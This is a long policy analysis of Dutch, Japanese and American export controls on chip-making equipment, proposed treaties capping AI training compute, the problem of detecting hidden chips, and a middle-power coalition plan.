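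In December 2024 the United States extended the rule to chip-making equipment. Suppose ASML builds a lithography machine in the Netherlands with a control chip from a Taiwanese factory, which made the chip using an American etching machine. The rule counts the chip as a product of American technology, so the lithography machine containing it comes under American law. *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2024), the text of the rule, presumes that every chip was made with at least one such American tool. Exporters must therefore treat a single chip anywhere in a machine as a warning sign that the rule applies. Nearly all modern equipment contains chips, so on paper the rule covers almost everything that ASML and Tokyo Electron make for advanced fabs.

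The US rule has two parts. One covers certain advanced machines sent to China or any other country under a US arms embargo. The other covers a wider range of equipment sent to companies that the US government has listed for their role in advanced chip production.

Washington then exempted the allies whose companies mattered most. Exports from a list of countries generally need no American licence under either part, unless the exporter has a Chinese parent company. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers the controls, justified this by saying that governments on the list have the authority to control the important machines themselves. ASML was exempt, and its shares rose slightly on the day (Euronews, 2024). The company said that the effect on its business would depend on whether the Dutch government reached a similar security assessment, and that it expected any impact to fall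 within its existing forecast (ASML, 2024). The Dutch Foreign Ministry replied that every country makes its own assessment (The Edge Malaysia, 2024). Tokyo Electron's continued work in advanced Chinese fabs suggests that Japan has had similar freedom.

The rule does not exempt South Korea. CSIS notes that it restricts Korean equipment and high-bandwidth memory even when Korean companies ship them from South Korea, although the country could gain an exemption by adopting equivalent controls.

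The rule has therefore been most useful to Washington as a threat. Allied governments can avoid American licensing by writing similar restrictions into their own law, as the Dutch did for ASML's 1970i and 1980i machines. If they refused and Washington applied the rule, ASML could be fined or lose access to American technology for selling without an American license. It would probably obey to avoid those penalties, as Total did when it left Iran under threat of American sanctions.

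### National lists instead of Wassenaar

Governments already had a body for coordinating such controls, the Wassenaar Arrangement that succeeded CoCom, but it was of little use here. Every member, including Russia, must agree before an item goes on its control lists. Members can usually add items only once a year, and an addition can take up to three years even when no member obstructs it. The arrangement's controls also cannot single out one state, as the American rules do with China. The United States and its allies instead turned to "Wassenaar minus one", an informal practice in which like-minded governments put the same items on their national lists.

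This made each government's own legal powers much more important. CSIS compared them for four kinds of control.

| Kind of control | United States | Allies |
|---|---|---|
| Listed goods | Can restrict a good for China alone | Can restrict goods outside Wassenaar, but not for China alone (Taiwan partly can) |
| Listed buyers | Lists Chinese AI and chip companies | No such power in the EU except through sanctions; narrower powers in Japan, South Korea and Taiwan |
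| Uses of a good | Restricts otherwise uncontrolled goods for advanced chip production in China | Only weapons of mass destruction and military uses, with a possible exception for the EU |
| Services | Restricts Americans' help to advanced Chinese fabs | Only help with weapons of mass destruction |

The Netherlands based its 2023 restrictions on an EU regulation that lets member states control unlisted goods for public security reasons. Japan used a 1949 foreign trade law. Neither country needed new legislation to control lithography machines, so CSIS concludes that a lack of legal power cannot fully explain why they took longer and did less than Washington wanted.

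The narrower powers of Japan and the Netherlands still matter. Reuters reported in 2023 that Japan would not presume that export applications should be denied, whereas the United States generally does for the chips it controls. Kevin Wolf, a former American export control official, told the Senate that the deal with the two countries left three gaps: they would still let their citizens help advanced Chinese fabs, they would not put Chinese buyers on a restricted list, and they would not specifically control supplies for China's own toolmakers.

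A national list can also be easy to avoid by moving production abroad. In 2019 Japan began to require individual licences for exports to South Korea of hydrogen fluoride and other chemicals used in making chips. A World Bank analysis found that Japanese companies responded by producing the chemicals at subsidiaries in South Korea. Japan had no equivalent of the foreign direct product rule to stop them. ASML would find it much harder to move production of its lithography machines because they depend on specialised suppliers such as the German companies Zeiss and Trumpf. Moving maintenance work or spare parts would be easier.

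### Looser rules on chips and a bill on machines

The United States has not substantially updated its controls on chips and chip-making equipment since December 2024, according to ChinaTalk. The Trump administration instead considered relaxing them, and officials argued over whether Nvidia should sell China the H20, a chip weakened to meet earlier limits, and later the more powerful H200. In 2025 the administration also agreed to suspend for one year a new rule that extended restrictions on listed Chinese companies to their affiliates. Nvidia was still selling advanced chips to China in late 2026, subject to some restrictions, according to *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026), an article on the Dutch technology news site IO+.

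The administration has also sought its partners' help without formal controls. In December 2025 it launched Pax Silica, a group whose members, including Japan and South Korea, promise to cooperate on AI supply chains, from minerals to chips. The group's political declaration is about securing supplies for its members and does not oblige them to keep particular machines from China, so it would give the equipment controls little support if the US government lost interest in them.

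Many in Congress want tighter controls. The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act, introduced in April 2026, would make allies copy American controls or face American restrictions on their companies. Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion* reports that the bill would bar immersion lithography machines from all of China and require licences, which officials would normally refuse, to supply or service equipment at the factories of five named Chinese companies, including SMIC and Huawei.

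The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170* (2026) allows 240 days for diplomacy, with one possible extension of 60 days. *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools* (Zhang, 2026) reports that the Senate version allows 150 days, with an extension of up to 90, and requires unilateral restrictions only if diplomacy has failed and further delay would harm national security.

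Under the House text, Washington could lift its restrictions on an ally that adopted matching rules. It would have to restore them within 60 days of finding that the ally had weakened those rules, including by approving licences too freely. The act would expire after five years, and it would forbid officials to grant the extension if this would harm American companies' technological lead over allied ones. Commercial rivalry is clearly part of the bill's appeal. American toolmakers have watched their competitors earn revenue from servicing, which ChinaTalk puts at up to a quarter of a company's income.

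European governments have reacted angrily to the bill. The Dutch government called its reach unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, 2026). Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden supported the Dutch government at a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November (Xinhua, *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill*, 2026). The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, said that if the bill passed, he would ask the American government not to enforce it. He also said that the Netherlands and the EU would consider countermeasures (Bakolia, *ASML Caught in US-China Chip Battle*). In early December Congress had not yet decided whether to attach the bill to the annual defence bill, which almost always passes.

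None of these governments proposed dropping its existing controls. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said the controls worked and he was willing to coordinate more closely with Washington as an equal. He had an obvious reason to say so while Congress was deciding, but the Dutch had kept their restrictions for almost two years while the United States loosened its own.

### What Chinese factories can make

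Restrictions on the best machines at first increased Chinese purchases of the next best. China's share of ASML's equipment sales rose from about 15 per cent in 2022 to 40 per cent in 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised*. By one estimate, China's fabs have more than doubled their stock of DUV machines since the end of 2023, to 340 or more. IO+ reports that the memory makers CXMT and YMTC have stockpiled enough of them for three years of expansion. A ban on new sales would therefore take years to limit those companies.

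Sales have since fallen. China accounted for 29.1 per cent of ASML's total sales in 2025 according to Zhang, or 33 per cent according to IO+, and ASML expects about 20 per cent in 2026. Part of the decline is probably due to full warehouses in China and soaring demand elsewhere rather than to the controls.

The ban on EUV machines has had a much clearer effect. SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, makes Huawei's AI processors with DUV machines, which have to print the finest patterns in several passes. Industry insiders estimate that only about 40 per cent of these chips work, compared with the usual 80. SMIC therefore needs about twice as many silicon wafers for the same output, and each wafer takes more machine time. David Dai of the broker Bernstein says that Chinese manufacturers cannot shrink their circuits any further with the tools they have.

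These difficulties help explain why Huawei produces far less AI compute than Nvidia, although the shortage of memory also contributes. The estimate of SMIC's yield comes from unnamed insiders and could be far from the true figure. Even so, a company that could buy EUV machines would be very unlikely to choose this method.

China has got round the controls on finished chips more easily than those on chip-making equipment. DeepSeek trained a leading model released in 2024 on Nvidia A100s that it had reportedly stockpiled before the first American rules. It trained its later R1 model on H800s, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought in several hundred thousand more chips. Nothing similar seems to have happened with advanced lithography machines. In June 2026 American officials were concerned that an EUV machine might have reached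 China, but ASML denied that it had shipped one. An EUV machine is hard to smuggle because of its size, and its new owner would still need spare parts and people who could run it.

Chinese toolmakers are catching up faster in some types of equipment than in others. Bernstein estimates that their share of equipment sales in China rose from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026. In etching and deposition, they are already at or near the standard required for advanced chips, according to ChinaTalk, although they may struggle to build enough machines. Lithography remains their weak point. Tom's Hardware found no confirmation that the immersion machine from SMEE, the main Chinese developer, was in production use.

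ASML's chief executive, whose company has billions of euros of sales at stake, argues that tighter controls would speed up China's switch to local chip-making equipment. He is probably right that Chinese fabs buy more local equipment when they cannot rely on foreign suppliers. But China had been trying to build a self-sufficient chip industry for decades before the 2022 controls, so the rising share of local equipment does not show how much of the progress would have happened without them.

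A servicing ban might affect output sooner than a ban on new machines. IO+ reports that the number of usable chips would start to fall within 12 to 18 months, and some experts cited by ChinaTalk think the machines would stop within a year. ChinaTalk doubts this, because most of the engineers who service them in China are Chinese and could change employers. Parts would be a greater problem. A DUV machine regularly needs a new laser, usually from ASML's subsidiary Cymer or the Japanese company Gigaphoton, though a Beijing company might supply a substitute. One lithography specialist, who writes under a pseudonym, fears that a Chinese competitor would hire ASML's local staff and take the machines apart to learn from them. No government has tried such a ban on lithography, so these forecasts are guesses.

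### If Washington dropped its controls

If the United States lifted all its controls on China but did not punish allies that kept theirs, the Netherlands and Japan could still keep China short of advanced lithography machines until Chinese companies developed their own. American companies could not fill the gap because none of them makes competing machines. The only important suppliers of immersion lithography machines are ASML, which is Dutch, and Nikon, which is Japanese.

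Japan's controls on etching and deposition equipment would be almost useless if the United States did not impose similar ones, because Applied Materials and Lam Research would sell to the same Chinese fabs. Tokyo Electron would lose customers without slowing China down. Canada and Australia were in a similar position during the grain embargo, when competitors profited from their restraint.

The allies have less leverage over high-bandwidth memory than their market share suggests. South Korean companies make most of it, but Huawei makes so few AI chips that even the smaller share made by Micron, an American company, could meet much of China's demand. Chinese buyers would have to outbid Micron's existing customers, which would be expensive while memory is scarce. Allied controls would therefore raise Huawei's costs substantially but not cut off its supply completely.

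The American rule also restricts South Korean sales of memory chips to China. If Washington withdrew it, South Korea would need its own restriction. CSIS found that every ally in its survey can control AI chips and equipment through a national list, so South Korea could probably adopt such a restriction, but it would have to do so just as the policy's largest supporter was leaving. The Dutch and Japanese controls on chip-making machines would be easier to sustain, because they would stay in force unless those governments repealed them.

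Taiwan's position is the most awkward because TSMC makes most of the chips that Nvidia would want to sell to China. Taiwan could refuse licences for direct shipments, but neither it nor any other ally has a real equivalent of the foreign direct product rule, so Nvidia could send the chips on to China once they had reached the United States. Taiwan could prevent this only by restricting exports to its most important customer and protector.

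Lost sales would vary by company. ASML expects total sales of €44 billion to €45 billion in 2026, so a Chinese share of 20 per cent is worth about €9 billion. The present rules allow those sales, so keeping the rules would not endanger them. ASML would be giving up the additional orders that China might place for EUV and newer immersion machines. At present it cannot make enough machines to meet demand, so it could probably sell most of those machines elsewhere. If the data-centre boom ended and demand fell, ASML would have a much stronger reason to press for access to China.

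A stricter policy would cost far more. ASML's chief financial officer has warned that a full servicing ban could reduce revenue by 14 to 15 per cent. That is about three quarters of China's share of revenue, so he presumably expects customers to stop buying machines that nobody can maintain. The allies have resisted American pressure to close this gap in the controls for years, so they would be unlikely to close it on their own.

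The Netherlands and Japan would find Chinese retaliation harder to bear without the United States, because they would be the likely targets. When Washington tightened its rules in December 2024, China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States and restricted graphite (Holland & Knight (2024)). China's ambassador to the Netherlands had already warned that Dutch cooperation with the American controls would have consequences. CSIS counts at least five Chinese laws since 2020 that expand the government's means of economic pressure, including powers to list foreign companies and to control goods outside China. Beijing could also offer large orders to whichever supplier country relaxed its rules first.

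The allies' past behaviour gives only limited reassurance about their will to keep the controls. The Dutch restrictions of 2019, 2023 and 2024 all followed American pressure, so there is no good example of the Netherlands acting first. But keeping a rule is politically easier than introducing one, and the Dutch government says it shares American concerns about advanced equipment. The Netherlands might follow the example Britain set with China in the 1950s by relaxing its controls on the 1970i and 1980i, which the United States restricted first, while keeping its ban on EUV machines.

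If the EUV ban stayed in place while Nvidia sold freely to China, it would do little to limit Chinese training compute, because Chinese developers could buy better chips than SMIC can make. It would mainly keep them dependent on imports, which a later American government could still cut off. The ban would tightly constrain Chinese training only if the United States or Taiwan also withheld those chips.

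## Training-compute caps led by the United States and China

Controls on chip-making machines restrict what another country can build. The most detailed proposal for a cap on training would also restrict its own members, starting with the United States and China, which train nearly all the largest models. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to halt work towards superintelligence, set it out in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They drafted it as a 15-article treaty and call its numbers guesses for negotiators to revise.

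### What members would accept

| Activity | Rule in MIRI's draft |
|---|---|
| Training a new model with more than 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an older model with more than 10^23 FLOP | Banned |
| Training with 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve in writing |
| Training with less than 10^22 FLOP | No approval |
| Running a cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips | Only in a registered facility open to inspectors |

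The ban would cover models that were already common in 2025. DeepSeek used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train its V3 model, and MIRI counts 50 to 100 models above the threshold by mid-2025. Anyone can download many of them, so the draft limits their further training rather than trying to recall them. A technical body could allow exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

Inspectors can check training only if they know where the chips are. Members would register their clusters within 120 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. The technical body would track new chips from the factory to the data centre. Members would normally refuse to sell outsiders AI chips or the machines that make them. Even a sale of chipmaking machines between members would need American and Chinese consent, because the buyer might build a chip industry and then leave the agreement.

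Better training methods could defeat a limit on computing power, so the draft also bans research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, along with the design of more efficient AI chips. According to the draft, governments could enforce this because few people can do the work, with an estimated 5,000 technical staff at the leading AI companies. Governments would interview researchers, protect whistleblowers and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Any member could request an inspection of a suspicious site. If the United States and China both approved, the host would have to open the site within 24 hours.

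Penalties would begin with extra monitoring and the surrender of hardware, followed by sanctions. As a last resort, a member could sabotage or bomb data centres, even in a country that had never joined, if it had credible evidence that someone was using them to build superintelligence. The other members would promise not to retaliate.

A member could leave on 12 months' notice if "extraordinary events" had endangered its supreme interests. During that year it would have to hand over its large clusters and chip-making machines or make them permanently unusable.

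### Why MIRI wants both states as founders

Researchers at MIRI estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China paused, the next developer would probably need a couple of years. The researchers also expect that only these two countries have enough influence to bring in nearly everyone else, and that neither would stop without checking for itself that the other had stopped. They therefore make the two countries the first members of the agreement's governing council, each with a veto.

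Some other states could stay outside the agreement. In a post on the forum LessWrong, the MIRI Technical Governance Team argues that the United States, China and their close allies would control so much of the chip supply chain that no outsider could make modern AI hardware. The chips outsiders already had would wear out or become obsolete. Members would offer outsiders supervised computing power for joining and block imports of their AI services if they refused. A researcher from a member state who moved abroad to continue banned work would risk arrest.

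The team admits that outsiders could still hire away researchers, improve algorithms and undercut members' companies. It thinks a country with few chips would need many years of research to cancel the coalition's hardware advantage, which is plausible for a small country working alone. But the team assumes that the countries with most of the chips have joined, and it calls their membership vital. Its argument therefore gives no reason to think MIRI's agreement could work without the United States.

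### From 29,000 chip-days to about 1,000

An H100 running at 40 per cent of its top speed performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. At that rate, one chip would take about 29,000 days to perform 10^24 operations, and a thousand chips would take about 29 days. Sixteen chips, the most that anyone could run outside a registered facility, would take about five years. MIRI estimates two years for 16 chips because it assumes faster, less precise arithmetic and chips running at 50 per cent of their top speed.

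Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so a thousand cost roughly $31 million. Many companies and almost any government could afford that.

The draft cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year, close to the pace Egan cites. At that rate, a developer would need a twenty-seventh as much after three years, or about 1,070 chip-days. A thousand chips would finish in 26 hours, and 37 chips, worth a little over $1 million at 2025 prices, would finish in 29 days.

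After just over four years at that pace, the same ability would take less than 10^22 FLOP, and MIRI's rules would no longer require approval. The head of the technical body could lower the thresholds immediately, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless both founders agreed to keep it. Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, alone cut the compute needed about sevenfold.

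This is why MIRI wants to restrict research, since effective restrictions would slow the decline. MIRI chose a low cap because nobody knows how much compute is dangerous. Today's largest models use far more than 10^24 FLOP, so the calculation does not mean that 37 chips could soon produce a superintelligence. If the danger began at 10^27 FLOP, a thousand chips would need 79 years to reach it today. After three more years of progress at the same rate, they would need about three years.

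### Finding hidden chips

A cap becomes harder to enforce as smaller clusters become able to break it. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) call the compute threshold at which an enforcement measure stops working the "enforcement breaking point". They apply the term to supervising known data centres, tracking new chips and finding hidden ones. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first, because small data centres look much like ordinary buildings.

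| H100 chips in the cluster | Days to 10^24 FLOP | Days for the same ability three years later | What an observer could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2.9 | 0.1 | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual for a building of its size |
| 1,000 | 29 | 1.1 | Chillers like those of a hospital or supermarket |
| 100 | 289 | 11 | A 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning |
| 16 | 1,808 | 67 | Two servers, with nothing visible from outside |

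In one test, software that searched satellite images found every data centre that used more than 10 megawatts, roughly the power of 10,000 H100s, but missed all the smaller ones in the sample. There are also many more small ones. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, about the power of 100 H100s. As the compute needed falls, the owners of these smaller sites can break the limit too.

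MIRI's cap is low enough for this to be a problem from the start, because a thousand hidden chips could break it in a month. Satellites would probably not find them, but sales records and informants would help. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace much of the rest, which would leave about a million unaccounted for. One per cent of those could complete a training run at MIRI's cap in three days.

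The 10,000-chip threshold for reliable detection comes from a single analysis of public information, and intelligence agencies may be able to detect smaller numbers of chips. The threshold also assumes that the owner is not trying to hide the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that a determined state could conceal between 10,000 and 100,000 of them.

A higher cap would be easier to enforce at first. *Keep the Future Human* proposes 10^27 FLOP, which 10,000 chips would take almost eight years to reach. After three years of progress at the same rate, however, those chips could train an equally capable model in about 107 days. The higher cap would also let members train models with 1,000 times as much compute as MIRI would allow.

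Monitoring built into chips would make known data centres easier to supervise. But Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, finds that the devices a treaty needs most, such as tamper-resistant meters that count a chip's operations, are the least developed. Ansari cites an estimate that developing them would take 18 months to four years, and installing them widely another four. By then more countries may be able to make advanced chips, which would make it harder to ensure that every new chip had a meter.

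Until then, members would depend mostly on human inspectors. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that inspectors working inside laboratories and data centres could make it extremely difficult to hide an unapproved training run. This is reasonable for sites that admit inspectors, but inspectors cannot check a data centre that nobody has found or enter a country that refuses them.

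### When limits should loosen

Most proposals treat a cap as temporary, so members need to know when it will rise. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) examined agreements from the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 to the Paris climate agreement and found that none stated what would have to happen for its purpose to be complete. Most of their exit rules dealt with countries that wanted to leave early.

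Finke compares several tests for raising a limit on AI. A fixed end date is easy to check, but it would arrive whether or not AI had become safer, and developers could spend the last months preparing to resume. A period without accidents would be weak evidence that larger models were safe, and someone who wanted to keep the limit could cause accidents deliberately. Progress in safety research would be a better guide, but experts do not agree on how much would be enough.

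Finke therefore recommends a five-year agreement, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for raising the cap. The conditions would cover AI systems that escape human control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If governments could not agree on them, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it. Any government that refused an extension would then have the kind of bargaining power Greece had over the oil price cap. Finke suggests members could let a smaller group decide instead. MIRI's agreement has no end date, and loosening it would require American and Chinese consent. That makes the limit more durable, but governments would have to accept a restriction that might last for decades.

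Finke would let a member leave on four months' notice, compared with 12 months under MIRI's proposal. Finke reasons that if a country outside the agreement, previously far behind, obtained enough chips for a training run at the limit, it would still have to build a data centre. The fastest construction of a large one so far took about four months, so members could leave in time to stay ahead. If no outsider could catch up, Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause.

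MIRI is more worried about a member that leaves to race ahead, and wants a year to take that member's clusters out of use. The two designs also assume very different caps. Finke's calculation applies to a limit close to the size of today's largest training runs. Under MIRI's limit, an outsider would need only a thousand chips, which it could put in an existing building. Four months could then be too long for members trying to stay ahead, and too short to dismantle a departing member's data centres.

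### If the United States joined and then left

MIRI's withdrawal clause uses almost the same words as the one in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, a 1972 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union to limit missile defences. The United States left that treaty in 2002. Suppose it joined MIRI's agreement and gave notice of withdrawal three years after joining.

The United States would keep its veto throughout the notice year, so it could block surprise inspections of its own data centres and any decision by the council to call for sanctions against it. The remaining parties to the Iran deal refused to let the United States use its rights after it had left. A compute agreement would need to go further and suspend a member's veto over its own case as soon as that member gave notice of withdrawal.

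The duty to give up hardware would probably fail as well. A government that left because it wanted more powerful AI would be unlikely to dismantle its data centres first. If it kept them, a cluster of 100,000 H100s could reach 10^24 FLOP in seven hours and 5 × 10^26 in about five months. Inspectors might notice the training at once, but they could not stop it.

The remaining members could then impose sanctions, and the agreement would allow them to attack the data centres, but few governments would dare to bomb a nuclear power. The promise not to retaliate would not protect them, since it binds only members and the United States would have left. MIRI's paper acknowledges that penalties did not stop North Korea, a far weaker country, from developing nuclear weapons after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

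Stronger safeguards have been proposed for members that fear another member will withdraw. The United States and China could install switches that let each shut down the other's clusters, use chips that need several countries' permission to keep running, or move important data centres to third countries. Ansari ranks enforcement built into hardware among the least mature technologies. The switches would also require the United States to let China shut down American data centres, which may be harder to accept than the cap itself.

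An American departure would weaken the agreement even if the remaining members kept obeying it. American companies could resume research, and any better methods they published or let leak would allow developers everywhere to train equally capable models with less compute. Small hidden clusters that had posed little danger could then become a threat.

If the United States left, China would have little reason to keep restraining itself. MIRI researchers expect that if one country left to race ahead, others might follow. If China did stay, it would be the only founder left on the council and would have to pay the whole budget unless the council had admitted other members. America's allies would be unlikely to accept that arrangement. The approval rule would also need rewriting, because an American inspector must sign off on every training run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP.

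The export ban could outlast the rest of the agreement because it applies to any nonmember. If the United States left and the Netherlands and South Korea stayed, the two countries would have to stop selling it chip-making machines and memory chips. An agreement that began without both founders would also need the two countries to be willing to do this, but they could not point to an earlier American promise.

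If members had stopped research and limited chip production, as the draft allows, before the United States left, it would resume AI development with older methods and fewer chips than it would otherwise have had. The cap would have delayed superintelligence but could not prevent it.

### Where Washington and Beijing stand

President Donald Trump has rejected a slowdown. After Chinese President Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He put the American lead at a year or more and accused China of wanting to stop American progress. Finke uses a much smaller estimate, about seven months. Either way, a cap that froze both countries at the same level would set back the United States more than China, and MIRI acknowledges that its agreement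 would give up the American lead.

China has stressed that humans must keep control of advanced systems, according to the news site Arab48. It also regulates AI heavily at home. Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes compulsory registration and testing of models, and says these requirements have not dramatically slowed innovation. The rules show that Beijing is willing to supervise developers, but they do not commit China to limiting training compute.

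*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two governments' September announcements of a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. Neither government mentioned limits on training in its announcement. They planned the next exchange for November, so the announcements are not evidence of what it achieved.

Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected arrangements for reporting incidents rather than a comprehensive agreement on AI. Chris McGuire, a former American national security official, thought the summit's modest results might be close to the most the two countries could achieve together, because China is close enough behind the United States in AI to believe it can catch up. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said both governments would first need to make their own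 companies report serious incidents and then agree on which incidents to report to each other.

MIRI outlines a gradual route to its proposed agreement, in which the two countries set up secure communication channels well before they accept any limits. The September agreement fits that early stage. MIRI also proposes that each government warn the other before large training runs at this stage. That would mean sharing information about the most advanced American projects, but Trump said after the summit that he was "not looking to open it up".

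## A compute agreement begun without the United States and China

Neither the United States nor China has shown any interest in capping its own training runs, so some researchers want other countries to begin without them. *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* proposes a treaty that middle powers could bring into force themselves and then use to press the two leading states to join. The treaty relies mostly on denial rules, since a cap on the members alone would hardly affect the largest training run.

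### Penalties fixed in advance

The drafters start with a country that cannot win a race to superintelligence or persuade the leaders to stop. Such a country may ally itself with one of the leaders and hope that the winner will respect its sovereignty, which the drafters call the "Vassal's Wager". But even a trustworthy ally could not protect it if that ally lost control of its own AI. The drafters conclude that most middle powers would be safer if nobody, including their allies, built superintelligence.

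Once the treaty was in force, members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and imports of non-members' AI services. They would also agree on a list of research activities too dangerous to tolerate, with a penalty for each. The penalties would rise from tighter export controls to targeted sanctions, then broad embargoes, and finally complete economic isolation. All members would impose each penalty together, so that outsiders would know what to expect and any retaliation would be spread across the group. A state could escape the penalties by joining the treaty and accepting inspections like those in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*.

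In extreme cases, members could claim a right of self-defence by arguing that some AI research is as threatening as an armed attack. But the UN Charter recognises that right "if an armed attack occurs", and members could not make the United States accept that a training run counts as one. Even members with nuclear weapons, such as Britain or France, would be threatening a much stronger nuclear power over work in a data centre. Members would therefore have to enforce the treaty through trade.

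The drafters hope that trade restrictions would make membership more attractive as the group grew. Eventually each superpower could badly hurt the other by joining, and the last one outside would face the rest of the world alone. The plan could work if one of them was losing the race and preferred a halt to defeat. But the drafters acknowledge that leaders who believed superintelligence was close might accept enormous losses for a chance of total victory. The coalition would therefore have to become powerful before leaders came to believe that.

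### The two 20 per cent thresholds

The treaty would take effect once its members accounted for at least 20 per cent of both world GDP and world population. The drafters chose these thresholds so that early signatories would not provoke the superpowers while the group was still too weak to influence them.

The shares below are approximate, from International Monetary Fund and United Nations estimates for 2025, with GDP at market exchange rates.

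| Member | Share of world GDP | Share of world population |
|---|---|---|
| European Union | 18.0% | 5.5% |
| Japan | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Britain | 3.4% | 0.8% |
| Canada | 1.9% | 0.5% |
| South Korea | 1.6% | 0.6% |
| These five together | 28.6% | 8.9% |
| India | 3.5% | 17.8% |
| All six | 32.1% | 26.7% |

The EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea and Canada would easily meet the GDP threshold but have less than half the required population. India's entry alone would make up the shortfall. Without India, they would need at least four other very populous countries, such as Indonesia, Pakistan, Nigeria and Brazil.

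India would therefore be in much the same position as Russia was with the Kyoto Protocol, and could ask for something in return. CEPS's *A 'Middle Power Coalition' and Why This Has Become a Global Necessity* (2026) calls India and Brazil swing states within the BRICS group, whose leading members include China and Russia. It also notes that Canadian, Finnish and EU leaders have taken their ideas for a coalition to New Delhi. India would probably ask for more computing power, since it has little of its own, and the parties to a treaty that slowed AI development would have to find some for it.

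The larger weakness is that neither threshold measures what members could withhold. India, Britain, France, Italy, Canada, Brazil, Spain, Mexico, Australia and Indonesia together have about 22 per cent of world GDP and 29 per cent of its people. They could bring the treaty into force if France, Italy and Spain found a way to restrict trade separately from the rest of the EU. But none of the ten makes EUV lithography machines, high-bandwidth memory or leading-edge AI chips, so an export ban by these countries would barely affect an American data centre.

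The Netherlands, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan make the lithography machines and their optics, most of the memory and nearly all the advanced chips. But they have only about 11 per cent of world GDP and less than 4 per cent of the world's population, so the treaty would not take effect even if all five signed it.

Plans for middle-power cooperation often choose members by size. Institut Jacques Delors' *What might an alliance of middle powers look like?* (2026) excluded the United States, China, Russia and Iran, then took the 20 most populous and the 20 richest of the rest, which gave 29 members, counting the EU as one. This method suits an alliance seeking legitimacy and large markets. A coalition that intends to deny inputs needs a third threshold, such as a minimum share of the world's output of memory chips and lithography machines.

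### Inputs that members could withhold

The table below adds Taiwan, which matters most of all, to the suppliers that Brookings names.

| Input | Who could withhold it | Main effect on American compute | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV machines and their maintenance | Netherlands | Slower growth in chip production, mostly in Taiwan | The machines' light source comes from California |
| High-bandwidth memory | South Korea | A severe shortage of new AI chips once stocks ran out | The memory goes into chips that members also buy |
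| Leading-edge fabrication | Taiwan | An almost complete halt to new AI chips | Taiwan relies on American protection |
| Optics, wafers and chip-making materials | Germany, Japan | Lower chip production | Hard to direct at one country |

Apart from a Taiwanese refusal, withholding memory could have the quickest effect. Without the South Korean makers, only Micron's 18 per cent of the memory market would remain. American data centres received about 78 per cent of new AI computing power in the first half of 2026. If memory use is roughly proportional to computing power, and Micron sold only to companies that supply those data centres, those companies could still get about 23 per cent of their usual memory (18 divided by 78).

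South Korea could not easily withhold memory chips from American data centres alone. Most of its memory goes to Taiwan for packaging, and the finished chips go to customers around the world. South Korea has no equivalent of the American foreign direct product rule, so it would need Taiwan to enforce conditions on the finished chips, or would have to stop selling to Nvidia altogether. Stopping those sales would also cut off European and Japanese buyers, and SK Hynix and Samsung would lose their best customer.

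The Dutch would face a similar problem with EUV machines, which mostly go to factories in Taiwan and South Korea. A ban on sales to the United States alone would hurt American plans to make more chips at home, but TSMC would still make Nvidia's chips. To limit those chips, the Netherlands would have to stop supplying TSMC, a Taiwanese company that had done nothing wrong.

### How long American data centres could carry on

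Even a complete ban would leave the United States with its existing chips. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) uses Epoch AI's data on large computing clusters to compare countries in October 2025. The United States had the equivalent of 1,079,000 H100 chips, China 231,000 and the other G7 countries 79,000 combined. The data do not cover every cluster, and the American total has grown since.

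At 40 per cent of top speed, 1,079,000 H100s would perform 10^27 operations in about 27 days. In practice, they could not all work on one model, because they are in many places and serve other customers. But even a tenth of them could finish a training run of that size in about nine months.

The lifespan of those chips under heavy use is uncertain. If 5 per cent failed each year, 90 per cent would still work after two years and 77 per cent after five. If 10 per cent failed each year, the figures would be 81 and 59 per cent. Spare parts might run short sooner, and electricity costs would give owners a reason to replace old chips if they could, but neither problem would force owners to stop training.

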